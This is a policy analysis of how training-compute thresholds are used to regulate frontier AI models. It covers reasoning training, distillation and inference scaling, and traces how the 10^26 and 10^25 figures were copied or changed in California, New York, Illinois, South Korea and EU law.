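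DeepSeek's models weaken the premise that compute tracks capability, as well as an assumption about how to count compute. Heim and Koessler had preferred to leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it usually adds only about 1%, but reinforcement learning added about 20% for R1-Zero. Simply adding those operations to the total treats them as equal to pre-training operations, though Epoch's examples suggest that reinforcement learning added far more capability per operation.

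The problem may shrink as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would match it within five months and noticeably raise the total. Growth could not stay that fast for long afterward, because the whole compute budget would have to grow with it.

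### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a hypothetical budget to explain why OpenAI probably chose a smaller final training run for GPT-5. In the example, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

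OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken too many experiments, and too much training data that OpenAI did not yet have, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer reports that Epoch analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

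According to Epoch's article, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Three times GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 6.3 × 10^25, so on these estimates the US threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the leading models of that period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rivals' best models.

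The finding weakens the claim that the most capable model at any moment is the one trained with the most compute. It does less to weaken the broader claim that the most capable models come from the companies with the most compute. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run of its flagship model shrank. A threshold applied to companies would have reflected this increase, which a threshold applied to single training runs would have missed.

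Epoch expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when Grok 4 still had the largest known training run.

### Compute spent on answers

A reasoning model can also improve its results after training by writing longer answers or trying a problem several times, and neither threshold counts this compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one attempt might require only 10^24 in a model that works much longer on each question. Ansari offers these figures as an illustration, without measurements.

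*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested how far this substitution goes. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, so the answer mattered to MIRI's own proposal. He combined Epoch's compute estimates with public records of benchmark runs, then compared models by their training compute and by how many tokens they generated on each benchmark.

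Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Either way, a tenfold cut in training compute required more than a tenfold increase in tokens. If the trade-off held over two orders of magnitude of training compute, Ansari's example would need roughly 200 to 600 times as many tokens. It probably doesn't hold that far, because scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined.

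The benefit also depended on the task. He compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every setting, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier benchmark, the smaller model gained more. If dangerous tasks resemble the harder benchmarks, long answers are a poor substitute for training compute on those tasks.

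These results make the case for training thresholds stronger than Ansari's example suggests, but the data are limited. Training compute is only estimated for most closed models, and the errors are large enough to change the trade-off. The benchmarks are mainly in science and mathematics. The price of answers is also falling, by a median of 73-fold a year for running one widely used set of benchmarks, although Ruiloba Portilla's other calculations gave very different rates. A developer or attacker who cannot afford 200 times as many tokens today may be able to in a couple of years.

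Tools make a model more capable without any extra training compute. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic's model can use outside tools and databases while it writes software, and notes that o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. The company that adds the tools may not be the one that trained the model.

### Distillation and work on other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. Distillation is an ordinary and legitimate way to make a model cheaper and faster to run. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

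A distilled model's own compute count leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. If a developer trained a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and a student with 3% as much, the student's count would be 1.5 × 10^24, far below the EU threshold. The student could not have reached the same ability with so little compute without the teacher. Epoch notes in its database that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash "implicitly includes" the compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from which Google distilled it. A distilled model can also outperform an earlier version of its teacher. The August 2024 version of Flash scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 45% for the February 2024 version of Pro.

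Distillation weakens the premise that developers can't easily get round a threshold, mainly when a company builds on someone else's work. If one company trained both the larger and the smaller model, a regulator would already know about that company from the larger model and could ask about the smaller one. If a second company trained the smaller model using the first company's published model or its answers, the regulator might not know that the second company existed.

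Other uses of compute are harder to count. Microsoft used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to generate training text for its small phi-4 model. This took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, which Epoch regards as an extreme case. Developers also train separate reward models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch writes that regulatory counts miss these models entirely, which is fair if a count simply adds pre-training and post-training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act may go further, since it covers "activities and methods" meant to improve a model's capabilities and lists only examples of them.

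The measurement problem is that developers know how many operations they have run but lack a clear rule for which operations count toward which model. How they assign operations can move a model across a threshold.

### From capability to risk

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, the best-known case against compute thresholds, questioned compute as a measure of risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. In Ansari's summary, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also argued that much of a model's capability depends on how people use it. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised real problems but had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which they defended as a way to choose which models to examine rather than as a measure of risk.

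Later tests partly support Hooker's position. On Epoch's GPQA data, some models with far less compute beat larger ones, and in mathematics the advantage of size eroded quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested a related claim from Hooker's later work, that bigger models are not reliably better on open benchmarks. They found that it depended on the task, and that larger models kept their advantage in knowledge.

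But none of these tests measured harm. A model that scores well on science questions could be more useful to a student or to someone building a weapon, and its score would be the same in either case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that training compute is a limited predictor of risk because it leaves out how companies distribute models and how widely people adopt them. For example, a mediocre model that ten million people rely on for medical advice could do more harm than a far more capable one used only inside a laboratory.

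Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued more broadly in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model by itself, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is running a sale or a fraud. If they are right, compute could still be a fair guide to risk across a large group of models but a poor guide to the risk of any one model.

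A compute threshold can be informative about risk and still misclassify many models. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 100 models are above a threshold and 1,000 are below it, and that 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second could cause serious harm. A model above the threshold is then 20 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, but 90 of the 100 models above it could not cause serious harm, and 5 of the 15 dangerous models are below it. A regulator could sensibly use this threshold to decide which models to inspect, but would be wrong to treat it as proof that a particular model is dangerous or safe.

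### How the defence of thresholds has held up

The first of three main replies from defenders of compute thresholds was that a filter can tolerate mistakes. This is still persuasive for models that a threshold catches by mistake, as long as their developers only have to file a report or run some tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" for how strictly a regulator treats a model, and that tests for dangerous capabilities should count most in deciding whether a model belongs in the top tier. The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter gives nobody a reason to test them. Regulators need another way to find those models, such as the EU's power to designate them.

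The second reply was that the most capable models still use the most compute. In 2025, Epoch expected that frontier capabilities would "likely continue to arise at the top of compute spend". Evidence from 2023 to 2025 supports this more strongly for companies than for individual training runs, as GPT-5 and Llama 4 Behemoth showed. The claim also fits the EU threshold better than the US one, which was too high to cover most leading models of the time.

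Views also differ on what happens when companies deliberately stay below a threshold. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker and so less risky model. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the American firm Cravath, suggest that developers might stop training early to avoid regulation and release models that are more biased and more prone to errors. Both effects are plausible. A weaker model is less help to a skilled attacker, but an ordinary user who trusts its answers may be worse off. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* similarly warns that developers might game the threshold instead of dealing with the risks.

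The third reply was that officials can update the threshold. If better pre-training algorithms were the only problem, they could lower it by a formula, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Epoch argues that such updates won't be enough, because reasoning training, distillation and synthetic data change how much capability each operation produces, and nobody yet knows by how much or how they interact.

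The Commission also faced pressure both to raise and to lower the threshold. DeepSeek was a reason to lower it, but Regnier pointed out in 2025 that many models were probably above it. Raising it would miss more models like DeepSeek's, while lowering it would cover many more that nobody considers dangerous.

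## How later laws copied, changed or dropped the numbers

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California and New York wrote its 10^26 threshold into their own bills, and South Korea's government chose the same figure for its AI Basic Act. The European Commission added new compute figures but kept the 10^25 threshold. Most of the changes lawmakers made concerned money, such as what a model cost to train or how much its developer earned.

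### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, notes that the bill "uses the same threshold" as Biden's reporting rule.

The analysis also quotes Wiener's own reasons, which are much more detailed than anything in the order. He argued that the average performance of AI models is predictably related to training compute, though performance on any single task is less predictable. He said the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 FLOP, and that safety tests suggested these models were not yet hazardous but showed warning signs that substantially larger ones might be. He therefore considered it prudent to test models above 10^26 FLOP before releasing them.

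This is a fair summary of the scaling research, but it only supports testing models somewhere above the existing ones. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have been equally consistent with it. The staff also made the reasoning less clear by naming GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of the frontier models the bill focused on, although Wiener said every existing model was below the threshold.

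To account for algorithmic progress, the spring 2024 version also covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 on common benchmarks. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained in 2026 would have met that test at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP (10^26 ÷ 9). The effective US threshold would then have been close to the EU's.

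Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what the test meant in practice and that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. They also argued that small models developed maliciously could be riskier than large ones developed responsibly. The committee's staff also worried that the test was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

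### A cost test in place of a capability test

By the final version, legislators had dropped the comparison with 2024 models and added a price. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, defines a covered model in two ways until 2027:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a compute cost above $100 million;
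- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost above $10 million.

Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. They would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Biden's order had required only reporting above the same number.

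The $100 million minimum was close to the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run in 2024, but it would have mattered more each year. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold each year, $100 million would buy about 2.2 times as much after three years, so a developer could have gone well past 10^26 before the bill applied. The bill would also have raised its dollar amounts with consumer inflation, even though computing was getting cheaper.

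From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, considering which models had proved likely to cause harm and what federal rules said. But it had no power to lower the $100 million cost minimum. This minimum protected small developers, but it also limited how far the agency could adapt the rules to new research. If the agency had found that better algorithms made models dangerous at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it could have lowered the compute threshold to that level, and the bill still would not have covered models that cost less than $100 million to train.

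Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that focusing on the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a rule based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

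### The number returns in SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who set out their advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on the report and became law on 29 September 2025. It again uses 10^26, despite Newsom's objection to compute as a measure.

SB 53 requires much less of developers than the vetoed bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. This addresses part of Newsom's objection, since a developer wrongly covered by the law now mostly has to publish documents. The law does little about the smaller models that worried him. The Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and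 that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The committee's staff explained the use of compute with scaling research. They wrote that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", so the frontier models at any given time are generally those that need the most compute. Their examples were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. By Epoch's figures, R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model closely related to R1, took about 3.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about a twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold, and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were probably below the threshold too. The staff relied on the general finding about compute but did not check the threshold against their own examples.

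AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Biden's order had not specified whether to count this later training. The wording covers reasoning training, which had become important since 2023, but does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train the teacher of a distilled model.

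SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. A company that modifies someone else's frontier model therefore has no duties under the law unless it uses that much compute itself. Read literally, the definition excludes a firm that downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses 10^25 more to modify it, although the modified model's total is above the threshold.

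The law then sorts frontier developers by income:

| Duty | Any frontier developer | With over $500 million in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
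| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The revenue figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a laboratory owned by a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by earning little itself. But a start-up with billions from investors and few sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and owe only the lighter duties for its first year or two on the market.

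Late amendments narrowed the law. According to the Assembly committee, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold. Without the second change, the bill could have covered a large developer's strong models that were trained with less compute. Based on Epoch's figures, even a flagship model such as GPT-5 can fall outside the definition.

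Anthropic, which had suggested 10^26 to the Commerce Department in 2023, supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

### Who can change California's number

An earlier draft of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The September amendments removed this power, so changing the 10^26 threshold takes a new law. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must report to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

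The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Anderljung and colleagues had favoured compute in 2023 for similar reasons. These criteria make it hard for the department to recommend much besides a revised compute figure or another money test, because developers don't know their models' benchmark scores or their rivals' compute before training.

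In comments on such definitions, the Institute for Law & AI argued that lawmakers should expect any number to become obsolete and make updates quick, regular and easy. SB 53 provides for regular advice but not for quick changes. The institute still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to the tests based on the developer alone that Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended.

### New York, Illinois and beyond

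New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act originally combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, as the final version of SB 1047 did. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. This was an attempt to cover models that distillation could keep below the operations threshold.

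Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState writes that the final version follows California's definition of which models are covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the amendment also replaced the compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with California's $500 million revenue test. New York thus gave up much of its own design to be consistent with California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking, which California's law lacks for its definitions.

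Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it is modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a duty rather than a new definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California's legislators removed from SB 53.

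Michigan's House Bill 4668 does not use a compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned that companies would struggle to comply with a patchwork of definitions if five or ten more states wrote their own, and suggested that states follow shared national or international standards. This concern helps explain why 10^26 spread, because companies don't have to do a second calculation when a state copies its neighbour's number, whether or not that number is still appropriate.

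Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same figure in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill they introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold to a government decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

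| Text | Compute figure | Money test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Compute cost over $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 version | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Follows California | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties |
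| SB 315, Illinois | Modelled on California and New York | Revenue over $500 million for audits |
| House Bill 4668, Michigan (bill) | None | Spending of $100 million a year and $5 million on one model |
| AI Basic Act decree, South Korea | 10^26 | None for the compute rule |

The money tests identify which companies can afford the duties, but they don't make compute a better guide to danger. Compute was a good indicator of which companies could afford the duties in 2023, but it becomes a worse one as it gets cheaper. Among these provisions, only SB 1047's early benchmark comparison and New York's rule on distillation were meant to catch capable models that had used little compute, and neither seems to have become law.

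### The EU's new figures

The AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk but gave no compute figure for the wider class of general-purpose models, so a provider of a small language model could not easily tell whether it had to write technical documentation and a copyright policy.

In spring 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, proposed a training-compute threshold for identifying such models in a working document. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reports that models able to generate text or images would be presumed general-purpose if their training took more than 10^22 operations. The Commission's final guidelines, published in July 2025, raised the threshold to 10^23. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

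Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the increase to 10^23 FLOP moved the threshold from a model with about 9 billion parameters to one with about 29 billion. GPT-3, trained with roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, is still above it. The 10^23 threshold is a proxy for breadth rather than risk, since a model can be general-purpose without being dangerous. Loss and benchmark scores measure breadth better than danger, so the scaling experiments support this use of compute somewhat better than they support the 10^25 threshold.

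The final guidelines accept the two methods that OpenAI used in 2018 to count compute, one based on operations and the other on chip time. Companies can therefore work out their own legal position with arithmetic that researchers developed to study other people's models. A provider may rely on an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

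### When changing a model creates duties

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Act doesn't say how much change makes such a company a provider. The AI Office's draft set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which meant a third of 10^22 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A company above the lower cutoff would have had to document only its own changes. The office knew of no modification at the time that would reach the higher cutoff, which it called "forward-looking".

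The final guidelines instead treat a company as a provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute. The fixed thresholds, now a third of 10^23 or of 10^25, apply only if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the draft would have set the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24, and the final guidelines set it at about 1.7 × 10^26, fifty times as high.

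The final rule can miss large changes to a model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added only about a fifth to the base model's compute but greatly improved its mathematics. If another company had done that work, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold and would not have become a provider. Under the draft, the same work would have used about 200 times the general-purpose threshold. A fraction of the original compute is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed because reasoning training gets so much more from each operation.

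The AI Office acknowledged in its working document that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and said it was looking for alternatives that were relatively easy to assess. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called this description an understatement. He doubted that the Commission could audit companies' compute figures and thought the approach broke with the European tradition of laws that do not depend on a particular technology.

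### Pressure to raise 10^25

The guidelines did not change the systemic-risk threshold, because only a delegated act can. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 experts and national governments had asked the Commission for an update, but it had not committed to one. He also reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and described the issue as a conflict between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable.

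Predictability is a good reason to be cautious about raising the EU threshold. Companies above 10^25 have already planned their safety work around it, and some would drop out of the class if the Commission raised it tenfold. Raising it to 10^26 would match the thresholds in American state laws and South Korea, and would return the EU to the number in the Council's draft of November 2023. But it would also exempt many models more capable than GPT-4, even though the Commission had wanted to cover GPT-4's generation.

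The consolidated AI Act of 27 July 2026 kept the 10^25 threshold set in 2023, so the Commission began enforcing the rules six days later with that figure. By then, nobody had used any of the powers to revise the main thresholds. The US Commerce Department had kept 10^26 in its 2024 proposal before Trump revoked the order. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so its annual updates never began.

### Definitions without a compute figure

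The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI "by its capabilities, without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". It covers AI agents and robots built on frontier models, and treats the frontier as moving with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a system. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as European universities and safety organisations.

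This definition avoids most of the problems that researchers found after 2023 with using compute as a measure. A distilled model, or one that improves by writing longer answers, counts as a frontier model if it performs like one. But the report creates no legal duties, so it can leave open which systems qualify. A law written this way would need someone to test models and rule on borderline cases, and a developer might learn only after training that the rules applied. The voluntary commitments of July 2023, which covered models "more powerful" than GPT-4, had the same difficulty.

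SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe how they respond. Compute determines which companies must do this, but each company chooses its own capability thresholds. The World Internet Conference report similarly calls for setting capability thresholds in advance and testing models before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

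Incident reports offer another way to find dangerous models without relying on their size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a reporting system partly because it can reveal harms regulators had not thought to look for. SB 53 created one but requires companies to report incidents only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For smaller models, reporting is "encouraged, but not required", so California may learn least about the models that Newsom warned the compute threshold would miss.
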